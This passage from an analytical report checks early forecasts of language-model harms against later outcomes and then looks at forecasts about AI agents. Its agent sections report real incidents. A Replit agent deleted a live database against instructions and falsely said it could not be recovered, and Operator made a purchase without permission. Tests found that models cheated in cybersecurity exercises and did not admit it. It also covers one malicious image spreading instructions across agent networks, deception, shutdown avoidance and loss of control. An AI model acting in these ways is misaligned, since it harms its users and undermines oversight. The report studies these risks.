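| Dependence on chatbots | Yes | Anticipated | Yes, for some users | Largely | Too low |
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes, in scattered examples | Mixed | Dangerous replies alleged, cause of deaths unresolved | Partly | Too low |
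| Delusions | Missed | None | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Toxic language | Yes | Observed | Yes, but now rare | Partly | About right |
| Stereotypes and unfair decisions | Yes | Observed | Stereotypes yes, decisions poorly documented | Partly | Uncertain |
| Unequal performance | Yes | Observed | Yes | Yes | About right |
| Memorised personal data | Yes | Observed | Yes, with few known victims | Yes | Too high |
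| Inference of private facts | Yes | Anticipated | Yes, mostly in experiments | Partly | Too low |
| Surveillance and censorship | Yes | Anticipated | Probably | Partly | Probably too low |
| Exposed conversations | Missed | None | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Jobs | Yes | Anticipated | Probably, for some groups | Partly | About right so far |
| Creative work | Yes | Anticipated | Yes, for some freelancers | Partly | Somewhat too low |
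| Energy and water | Yes | Observed | Yes | Largely | About right globally, too low locally |

Weidinger and colleagues named 16 of the 19 harms. They missed delusions and exposed conversations, and their scope excluded fake sexual images. They gave too little weight to eight of the 16, too much to two and about the right amount to five. The evidence on the remaining harm, stereotypes and unfair decisions, is too thin to judge whether they weighted it correctly.

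All eight under-weighted harms were labelled at least partly "anticipated", while both over-weighted harms were labelled "observed" by 2022. The forecasters wrote most about problems they could already measure. Some of this pattern comes from the scoring. The verdicts are based partly on how much the forecasters wrote about each harm, and the 2022 paper only outlined the anticipated risks, so almost any anticipated risk that later did serious harm would look under-weighted. It may have been reasonable for the forecasters to write less about risks they knew less about, but a developer who used the paper to decide what to fix would have found far more detail on memorised data than on fraud.

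### Did the anticipated risks become observed?

The 2021 report labelled ten risks "anticipated". All ten now count as observed by the standard of the 2022 paper, which required only some evidence from language models.

Only six harms pass the stricter test of having reached people outside a laboratory: disinformation, fraud, malicious code, overreliance, damage to creative work and the inference of private facts. Most of the evidence on inference still comes from experiments. The other four are less settled. Governments have probably used language models for surveillance, and AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. Models have disclosed secrets such as access keys, but few victims are known. American courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot company exploited its users' trust.

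None of the ten has clearly failed to appear, so Weidinger and colleagues were right that more of the anticipated risks would be observed. This doesn't show that they could tell likely harms from unlikely ones, because they didn't publish a list of harms they expected not to happen.

### Three ways to rank the harms

The biggest mistake in the forecast depends on what makes one harm more important than another.

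| Ranked by | Near the top | Near the bottom | Biggest mistake in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Fraud, fake images | Job losses, energy use | Saying too little about fraud |
| Severity of each case | Suicide, images of child sexual abuse | Exam cheating | Mentioning suicide only in scattered examples |
| Number of people affected | False answers, exam cheating | Memorised personal data | Giving exam cheating one sentence |

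Memorised personal data ranks low on all three measures, so it fairly clearly got too much attention. The ranking of exam cheating depends most on which measure is used, because cheating affects a large share of students but a single case rarely makes the news or ruins a life.

Incident counts are also weighted towards recent harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, so almost half of the three-year total comes from 2025.

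Combining the severity of a harm with the number of people affected requires deciding how many minor harms equal a grave one. If ten million people each lose an hour to false answers, they lose about 1,140 years in total. If a 16-year-old who dies loses 65 years of life, the false answers are, by this measure, as bad as about 18 such deaths. Many people, including most parents, would reject that comparison, and the experts who rated incidents for MIT's tracker hardly agreed on severity.

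Companies also rank harms by their cost to investors. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies responsible disclosed before and after them. In half the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power.

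A company can expect a harm and have no duty to tell investors about it, so this doesn't show that the companies failed to foresee those harms. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Google's parent, Alphabet. Still, the study shows how much a list of risks depends on who it is written for. DeepMind's researchers wrote about several harms to society that hardly appear in company filings.

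### Six methods of forecasting harm

Weidinger and colleagues seldom said which line of reasoning led to each entry, so the table below is partly a reconstruction. It also includes a few forecasts by other researchers.

| Method | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy with older technology | People became attached to chatbots they knew were machines | Most general chatbots did not copy the female personas of voice assistants |
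| Reasoning from how models are trained | Models still present likely falsehoods as facts | Training on human approval produced flattery |
| Extending defects measured in current models | Models still work worse in some languages | Many newer models favour Black applicants' names, reversing the expected bias |
| Asking what an attacker gains and pays | Personalised scam emails work better than generic ones | Cheap propaganda often reached almost nobody |
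| Asking how many people will use a product, and for what | Answering prompts came to use more energy than a final training run | Data centres raised electricity costs for their neighbours |
| Confining the forecast to present capabilities | Propagandists used models for short posts, which GPT-3 already wrote well | AI agents carried out cyberattacks |

Analogies with older technology predicted users' behavior better than they predicted product design. People's social instincts did not change between the early chatbots and ChatGPT, so experiments with older systems were a good guide to how users would behave. Companies, however, could respond to criticism of voice assistants by designing their products differently. The comparison with video recommendations was a good one because chatbot companies, like video platforms, can earn more by giving users what they respond to.

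The forecasters produced their most precise explanations by reasoning about how models are trained. Their explanation of why models give false answers held up as well in 2026 as in 2021. But this method depends on developers continuing to train models in the same way. When developers began to reward answers that people liked, models acquired a new fault and lost some old ones, including most of their toxic language.

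Forecasts based on measured defects become less reliable as they get more attention, because the defects researchers can measure are also the easiest for developers to fix. Hiring tests are a likely example, since the expected bias mostly disappeared for names but persisted for dialect.

Forecasting harm from what attackers find difficult worked when forecasters correctly identified the hardest step. For scam emails, Weidinger and colleagues correctly identified it as persuading the victim rather than sending the message. For propaganda, they and others chose writing, but finding an audience was harder. The method was sound in both cases, but forecasters have to consider how hard every step is before deciding which one AI will make easier.

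Asking who would use a product was the most neglected method, and it might have corrected several of the worst misjudgements. Anyone who asked which large group most often has to write essays reluctantly would have thought of students. Participants in the 2020 workshop on GPT-3 did raise essay writing in schools. The same method also points to lonely people and employees with confidential documents to summarise as likely users. It is less useful for predicting where a harm will fall, because two data centres can use the same amount of power and affect their neighbours very differently.

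Forecasts based only on present capabilities are less likely to be fanciful, but they go out of date quickly. The 2021 report's prediction that coding tools would need less and less human correction held up better because it was based on a trend.

### Were they better at naming harms than explaining them?

The verdicts support the idea that forecasters predict the kinds of harm better than they predict who will cause them, how, and how often. Weidinger and colleagues named 16 of the 18 harms within their scope (89%), but only six of those 16 (38%) happened fully or largely as they had described. They gave about the right weight to five of the 16 (31%), though weight is only a rough substitute for frequency, which they did not estimate.

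The comparison is a little unfair, because a detailed prediction is harder to get right than a vague one. "Criminals will use language models for fraud" would come true through any of hundreds of schemes, while "a model will imitate a colleague's writing style" describes only one. The result also depends on how harms are categorized. If delusions counted as a form of overreliance, the forecasters would have missed only one harm.

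Several of the errors about who would cause harm have the same cause. The forecasters usually traced a harm to the training text, a malicious person or a user who trusted the model too much, and paid less attention to developers' decisions about finished products. Yet xAI's instructions led Grok to praise Hitler, OpenAI's choice of reward made GPT-4o flatter its users, and a sharing feature put private conversations into search results.

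The public seems to have a similar blind spot. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of faults they could see in a model's output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of problems that began with choices about design and release. Hardly anyone outside a company sees it make such choices, for example when it decides how to reward a model.

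### When researchers had to predict the effects of their work

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements, which give an unusually broad view of how researchers thought about harm just before DeepMind published its list.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 and counted the subjects they raised:

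| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Work and employment | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

These figures include benefits as well as harms, and the papers covered all of machine learning, so they don't directly measure fears about language models. But they suggest that DeepMind's emphasis on bias was common in the field. Only about 10% of the statements mentioned when an effect might occur, and most of those only distinguished immediate effects from later ones. DeepMind's researchers also gave no dates.

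In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) borrowed Arthur C. Clarke's term "failure of imagination", which means having too simple a picture of the future. They examined 35 NeurIPS papers before the conference and found that some researchers attributed bad intentions to users but never to developers. Others overlooked groups of people whom their work might affect, or were sure it could do no harm. This is a short position paper rather than a study of design teams at work, so it doesn't show how common these failures are. But blaming only users closely resembles the gap in the 2021 forecast.

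Researchers may fail to anticipate harms as much from lack of time and method as from lack of imagination. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers at North American universities. They generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no established procedure for it, and academic careers reward rapid publication.

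Developers often fail to describe risks even when they are given a section for them. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model descriptions on the Hugging Face website with a section about risks, and in 52,983 the developer had left the default text asking for the information. DeepMind's team, by contrast, held workshops and reviewed research for most of a year, which probably helps to explain why its list of risks covered so much.

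Companies do not always add a risk to their list after experiencing it, either. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,049 incidents of a type that the company had not previously disclosed as a risk. The company disclosed that type of risk or reported the incident by its next regular filing in only 9% of cases.

### Forecasts with scores

Contests about AI progress avoid much of the vagueness of risk lists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", who have an unusually accurate record on questions of many kinds. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, of which 38 now have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

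Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
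| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, a 2.3% probability for something that happened gives a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume nothing would change or to extend the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow changes, which suit simple rules.

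A smaller contest run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that AI performance after the first year far exceeded what the forecasters had thought likely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

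These results make it harder to defend a harm forecast that assumes models will stay as they are. They also suggest that forecasters could easily do better by extending the trend in each relevant ability by a few years and asking what people could then do. In 2021, this method would have suggested that models would come to write and correct code with little help. But better forecasts of ability would not have been enough, because someone who had correctly predicted the Olympiad result would still not have known that users would mourn the loss of GPT-4o.

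AI may make it easier to estimate the probabilities of a long list of harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on an ongoing test of questions about future events. Someone would still have to think of the harms and write questions precise enough to score.

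### Starting from past incidents

RiskLens is a tool that helps a product's designers learn from other people's failures. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built it from 2,034 incidents in the AIAAIC collection and 10,443 AI products listed on the website Product Hunt. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes each product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field in which people use it and the kind of output. RiskLens then calculates how relevant an incident is to a product:

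relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and incident share a feature and 0 if they don't, and s measures how similar their descriptions are. The β values are weights learned from 40,000 examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The type of technology has the greatest weight of the eight features. The designer sees the five most relevant incidents, along with an imagined scenario for the new product, risk ratings and suggested precautions.

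For an email marketing service, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program, which compared only the wording of the descriptions, recommended a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. A judge preferred RiskLens's recommendation in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. It did so in 85.3% of comparisons for products that appeared after RiskLens's training data ended, even though the share of products built around autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%.

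The judge was GPT-4o, which had also supplied the relevance ratings used in training. Human reviewers agreed with it in 86% of the 50 comparisons they checked, but nobody tested whether the products went on to cause the recommended harms. In a separate study, 21 users rated their risk assessments more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no comparison group, so spending more time on the task may have helped.

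RiskLens is a systematic form of reasoning by analogy, so it cannot identify a harm that nobody has yet reported. It could have shown the makers of a new chatbot what happened to Lee Luda's users. It would probably be most useful to the many start-ups that repeat known mistakes and least useful to a laboratory releasing something new.

### Predicting rare behaviour from small tests

Even a good test can miss behaviour that appears once in many thousands of conversations. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a question that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. The probability of at least one dangerous answer is

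1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A developer who tried 1,000 such questions once each would have only a 1% chance of seeing one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each question's probability of producing the bad answer, even if the model gives a safe answer when tested. They then look at the questions with the highest probabilities. As the number of questions grows, the highest probability, p, tends to rise in a regular way, in which −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

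| Number of questions | −ln p | Highest probability, p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

The researchers tested this method on Claude models with questions designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest question were that close. Their method underestimated this risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

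Unlike the 2021 and 2022 lists, this method estimates how often a model will misbehave. But it assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken during long conversations, which tests using single questions would have missed. The experiments also covered increases of only up to about a thousandfold in the number of questions, while going from 1,000 test questions to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts is an increase of 2.5 million times. Finally, the method predicts only a model's answers, and the medical experiment showed that people's decisions can differ greatly from those answers.

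### How much the comparison can prove

Sixteen named harms are too few to rank six methods with any confidence. They also come mainly from one team and are not independent of each other. The decision to train models on human preferences affected the verdicts on toxic language, bias and emotional reliance. If developers had chosen another approach, reasoning from how models are trained might look like the best method.

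The methods also overlap. The forecast about scam emails relied on the criminals' costs, what GPT-3 could already write and experience with older scams, so nobody can say how much credit each deserves. Hindsight also makes the methods harder to judge, because it is easy to say now that propagandists lacked an audience or that students would cheat. The hits and misses in the table were chosen after the outcomes were known, and another editor could choose examples that favoured a different method.

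A fairer comparison would have to begin before the outcomes were known. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to different methods, give them all the same new product and ask for dated probabilities of specific harms. The list would need to include some harms the researchers thought unlikely. After two or three years and several products, the scores would begin to show which methods work.

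## What the record implies for forecasts about AI agents

Researchers were already predicting harms from AI agents in 2021, when hardly anyone had used one. An agent carries out a task in several steps, such as running code or buying things on websites, with little human direction. People now use agents widely, but there is still little evidence about the harm they do by accident, so people making forecasts about agents can still learn from the mistakes in the 2021–2022 forecasts.

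### What forecasters have predicted

In their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on distant capabilities. For some of these, they referred readers to another DeepMind paper, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). Four of its six authors also worked on the report, so the team knew about these risks and chose to treat them separately.

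Kenton and colleagues were mainly concerned with misspecification, in which designers ask for the wrong thing by mistake. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure, and a capable system may then score well without doing the job. In one experiment, developers rewarded an agent for successful negotiation but forgot to require ordinary language. The agent developed a language that worked when negotiating with earlier versions of itself but that people could not understand.

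They also predicted deception, which they defined without reference to intent. A system deceives someone if three things are true:

- The person responds to something the system communicates or withholds.
- The response would be appropriate if a certain claim were true, but the claim is false.
- The response benefits the system, for example by increasing its reward.

When a coding agent falsely reports that a program works, the report is deception if the user's approval increases the agent's reward, and an error if the agent gains nothing from it.

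The third prediction from DeepMind researchers was that an agent might manipulate people. It might influence them to give it better feedback, or persuade someone in charge of it to connect it to the internet. Their examples of manipulation included compliments and superficial sympathy, which is close to how GPT-4o behaved in April 2025. They described something like sycophancy nine months before the 2021 report appeared, but the report did not include it.

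Kenton and colleagues considered only systems that produce text. They thought these would probably be easier to control than systems that act, but noted that someone could connect a model's text to equipment. In most of today's agents, a model similarly writes commands that other software carries out.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. It describes a system as more agentic if the system works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a person in between, pursues a measurable objective and plans over a long period. A student who uses a search engine for a literature review still has to choose and read the papers, but would only have to give a more agentic system the topic.

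Chan and colleagues worried most about slow harms. Institutions might hand over one decision after another to systems whose long-term plans nobody understands, and the few companies that build the systems would gain power. They also warned that getting money or avoiding shutdown would help an agent achieve almost any goal. The evidence in 2023 was that a certain kind of training made a language model express such aims more often, though they stressed that expressing an aim is different from acting on it.

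*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) predicted that assistants with more autonomy would cause more accidents by misinterpreting instructions, and would make misuse more damaging. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described three ways groups of agents can fail: agents with the same goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude.

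The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people have less chance to step in before an agent's mistake does harm. It also discusses loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report concluded from evidence from before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant areas.

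### Real events

The best-known accidents with agents have been fairly small. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything. This resembles the accidents Gabriel and colleagues predicted, because the agent did more than it was asked to.

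A more serious case fits their explanation less well. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly reported that he could not recover the data. The problem was that the agent did not follow a clear instruction. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate the databases that agents work on from live ones.

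Real events that involve several agents or slow harm are harder to find. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum where bots meant to improve discussions ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the human members. This did no real harm. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have pushed up rents across the United States. That algorithm was not a language model, but the case fits their worry about harm that builds up from many small decisions.

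None of these cases shows how often agents fail, because nobody publishes the number of tasks that agents complete without trouble.

### Tests

Tests do provide rates, but only for the situations that researchers choose. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave models cybersecurity exercises with set limits. It counted as cheating any action that went outside those limits or that the rules banned. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor checked the record of each run and may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

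Every model cheated in some runs. The table gives the results for four of them, from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each model had 475 runs.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

According to CyberScoop, the British researchers found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and they suspect that the cheating comes from training. This supports the 2021 argument about misspecification and suggests that developers can reduce cheating. However, a model that cheats just as often could still do more damage as it gets better at cheating.

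The models also failed to acknowledge their cheating, and when a user challenged them, fewer than half said the cheating was wrong. This comes close to the deception Kenton and colleagues predicted, though by their definition hiding a cheat counts as deception only if the hiding benefits the model.

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which a single malicious image affected a whole network of up to a million agents, because the agents passed on harmful instructions in their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. People supervising such a network might have little time to react.

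Hammond and colleagues tested how errors build up. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles again and again in different styles, and after each rewrite it answered ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A steady loss of 6% per rewrite would be enough to produce this result:

0.96 × 0.94⁸ = 0.59

An editor who checked a single rewrite might consider a 6% loss acceptable. A newer model than GPT-3.5 would probably lose less in each rewrite, but the losses would still accumulate in any chain of agents where nobody checks the work against the original.

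In another experiment, the same researchers trained one driving model to follow American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another to follow Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in two of 40. Each model did what its designers intended, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem. Because the researchers chose rules that conflict, the experiment shows that such failures are possible but does not show that they are common.

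### What each forecast relies on

The main predictions about agents rely on different kinds of evidence. The table's grouping is an editorial judgement, and some harms could go in more than one row.

| Basis of the forecast | Harms | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Defects seen in laboratories | Cheating, deception, errors that build up between agents, loss of control | Developers may fix the defects, or tests may not resemble ordinary use |
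| Attackers' incentives | Break-ins, fraud, taking over other people's agents | Forecasters may misjudge which step is hardest |
| Mass adoption | Unwanted purchases and deletions, many agents failing together, gradual loss of human control over decisions | Some of the harm builds up slowly and is hard to trace |

**Laboratory defects.** In 2021 forecasters wrote most about defects they could already measure, and cheating by agents is now one of those. Published results for each model give developers a reason to reduce cheating in the tested scenarios. But developers might fix only what is easy to check, as with names and dialect in the hiring tests. Agents could then stop breaking explicit rules but still do poor work that looks adequate. Forecasters should give such work more attention than its share of published results suggests.

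Forecasts of loss of control depend most heavily on laboratory evidence and theory. The 2021 record is little help in judging them, because none of the 19 harms reviewed earlier resembles loss of control. Laboratory tests do show some behaviors that could contribute to it, such as models breaking rules without admitting it, but a forecaster still has to explain how these would combine into something people could not stop.

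Forecasts of propaganda went wrong because writing was not the hardest step. Agents already do much of the work in some cyberattacks, so forecasters should ask what still limits criminals. One limit is the difficulty of getting hold of the money. If an agent can read its owner's email and make payments, criminals could try to get the money by deceiving the agent instead of the owner. The risk therefore depends on how many people give agents access to their accounts and how easily criminals can deceive those agents.

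**Mass adoption.** Forecasters who asked who would use chatbots, and for what, would have thought of students and lonely people. For agents, the same question points to people who want to avoid tedious dealings with companies and public offices. Agents can request refunds, file complaints and apply for jobs with almost no effort from their users. Offices that have to answer every request could therefore face floods of text like the one that made *Clarkesworld* close submissions. Few forecasts pay much attention to this risk, perhaps because a single refund request is harmless.

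Small failure rates also matter more when people use a product often. Suppose someone gives an agent ten tasks a day for 30 days, and it cheats independently on 1% of them, far less often than the four models in the British tests. The chance of at least one cheat is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Most of the cheating would do little harm, and agents may have fewer opportunities to cheat on real errands than in a test. But a rate of cheating that looks low in a test can still mean that most regular users will encounter it.

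**Developers' decisions.** Forecasters in 2021 often overlooked developers' choices about finished products. With agents, some of the most important choices concern permissions. The damage to Lemkin's database depended on the agent's access to live data as well as on its behaviour, and a forecast that considers only behaviour will miss the effect of access. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) makes a similar argument about testing. In its invented example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot about feeling overwhelmed, another program classifies this as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report. Tests of the language model alone would not show which part of the system had caused the problem.

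### What the forecasts leave out

Each forecast leaves out some risks, which a reader could easily forget. Kenton and colleagues excluded malicious use. Hammond and colleagues excluded risks that a single agent could pose in much the same way as several agents could, including the problem of making one agent do what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and, unlike the 2025 edition, does not cover bias, environmental damage, privacy or copyright.

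These are reasonable ways to divide up the work, but a forecast can miss harms that fall outside its scope. The 2021 lists covered text but not images, and companies later put both into one chatbot. Privacy could be a similar gap in forecasts about agents. An agent may need passwords, emails and a calendar to do its job, so its records could reveal more than the chatbot conversations that appeared in Google search results in 2025. Gabriel and colleagues discuss privacy, but a government that relied only on the 2026 report would find little about it.

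People who never chose to use an agent may also get too little attention, although non-users suffered most of the harm in the incidents that Li and colleagues studied. Non-users harmed by agents could include a clerk who has to answer 500 automated complaints and a customer whose data someone else's agent deletes.

### Where the comparison with 2021 fails

The record is a less reliable guide to agents than to chatbots because agents can act on their own mistakes. A chatbot's false answer usually did harm only if a person acted on it. In the medical experiment described earlier, people often ignored what the chatbot suggested, which sometimes protected them. An estimate of harm from agents would therefore be too low if it were based on how often people followed chatbots' bad advice.

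Agents also improve quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A forecast that takes two years to research and publish may describe agents that are no longer used. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by predicting a trend. They expected companies to deploy increasingly agentic systems, despite the systems' likely failures, because the financial incentives were strong. Companies have since done so.

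The most important difference is that agents might cause harms that are too rare to appear in any record but severe enough to matter more than everything in it. Statisticians have a simple rule for events that have not happened yet. If n independent attempts have produced no disaster, the highest rate of disaster that is still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / n

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents have completed 300 million tasks without a disaster. The true disaster rate could still be as high as one in 100 million tasks. If agents then carry out ten billion tasks a year, that rate would mean 100 disasters a year. Real forecasts are harder, because each new model can behave differently, so earlier models' safe tasks are only partial evidence about it.

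An absence of disasters is therefore weak evidence of safety, but someone could use the same argument to defend even a far-fetched fear. A fear is more credible when there is evidence of the steps that would lead to the disaster. Aviation and other dangerous industries collect such evidence by recording near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. Tests for cheating are a partial substitute, because they can reveal some of the steps before anyone is hurt.

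Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The 2026 report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 show how waiting can go wrong, because a reasonable observer in 2024 could have concluded that the danger was small. But the correction to the famous estimate of AI's carbon emissions shows that early figures can also be far too high. The record doesn't support a general rule of acting early or late, but it does support making forecasts precise enough to show, within a year or two, whether someone is acting too early or waiting too long.

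### Turning a vague risk into a forecast

Gabriel and colleagues sensibly warn that greater autonomy brings a greater potential for accidents, but nobody could score that warning. Part of it appears in the table as a forecast, and the wording and probability are editorial judgements.

| Part | Original warning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Accidents from badly specified or misinterpreted instructions | An AI agent deletes data or spends money without permission, and nobody was trying to use it to cause harm |
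| Date | None | Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 |
| Threshold | None | A loss of at least $10 million to one organisation |
| Probability | None | 25% |
| Source that settles it | None | The AI Incident Database on 31 March 2028 |

The database accepts alleged harms, so its entry must cite a public statement, company filing or court document in which the organisation or the agent's developer confirms both what the agent did and the size of the loss. Official reports would be a poor alternative because, as Sidhu and colleagues show, the EU's AI Act and California's law both define reportable incidents narrowly. If an agent deleted a company's database, that might not qualify. For incidents that do, the EU gives companies between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm, and California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

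The threshold is a sum of money because MIT's pilot test showed that even experts disagree about what counts as severe. This threshold would miss some losses that are spread across many organisations. If one fault cost 1,000 small firms $20,000 each, the total would be $20 million, but no single organisation would reach the threshold. A second forecast could cover that case.

The probability comes from two guesses. One is that about two such losses will occur somewhere in the world in 2027. The other is that each has a 15% chance of becoming public with the necessary details. This is higher than the 9% disclosure rate that Allmendinger and colleagues found, because a loss of $10 million is harder to hide than most incidents. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one confirmed case is about

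1 − e^(−2 × 0.15) = 26%

The forecast rounds this to 25%. It would be 14% with one expected loss instead of two, and 45% with four, so someone who disagrees with the forecast can say which guess is wrong. If no confirmed case appears, the forecast will get a good Brier score of 0.06, but agents may still have caused such losses, because companies may not have disclosed them.

The same question with a higher threshold would cover rarer, more severe harm. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a $10 million loss and a 1% chance to a $1 billion loss. Multiplying each probability by the loss gives $2.5 million and $10 million. On these figures the less likely accident deserves more attention, although it would probably not appear in an incident database for decades.
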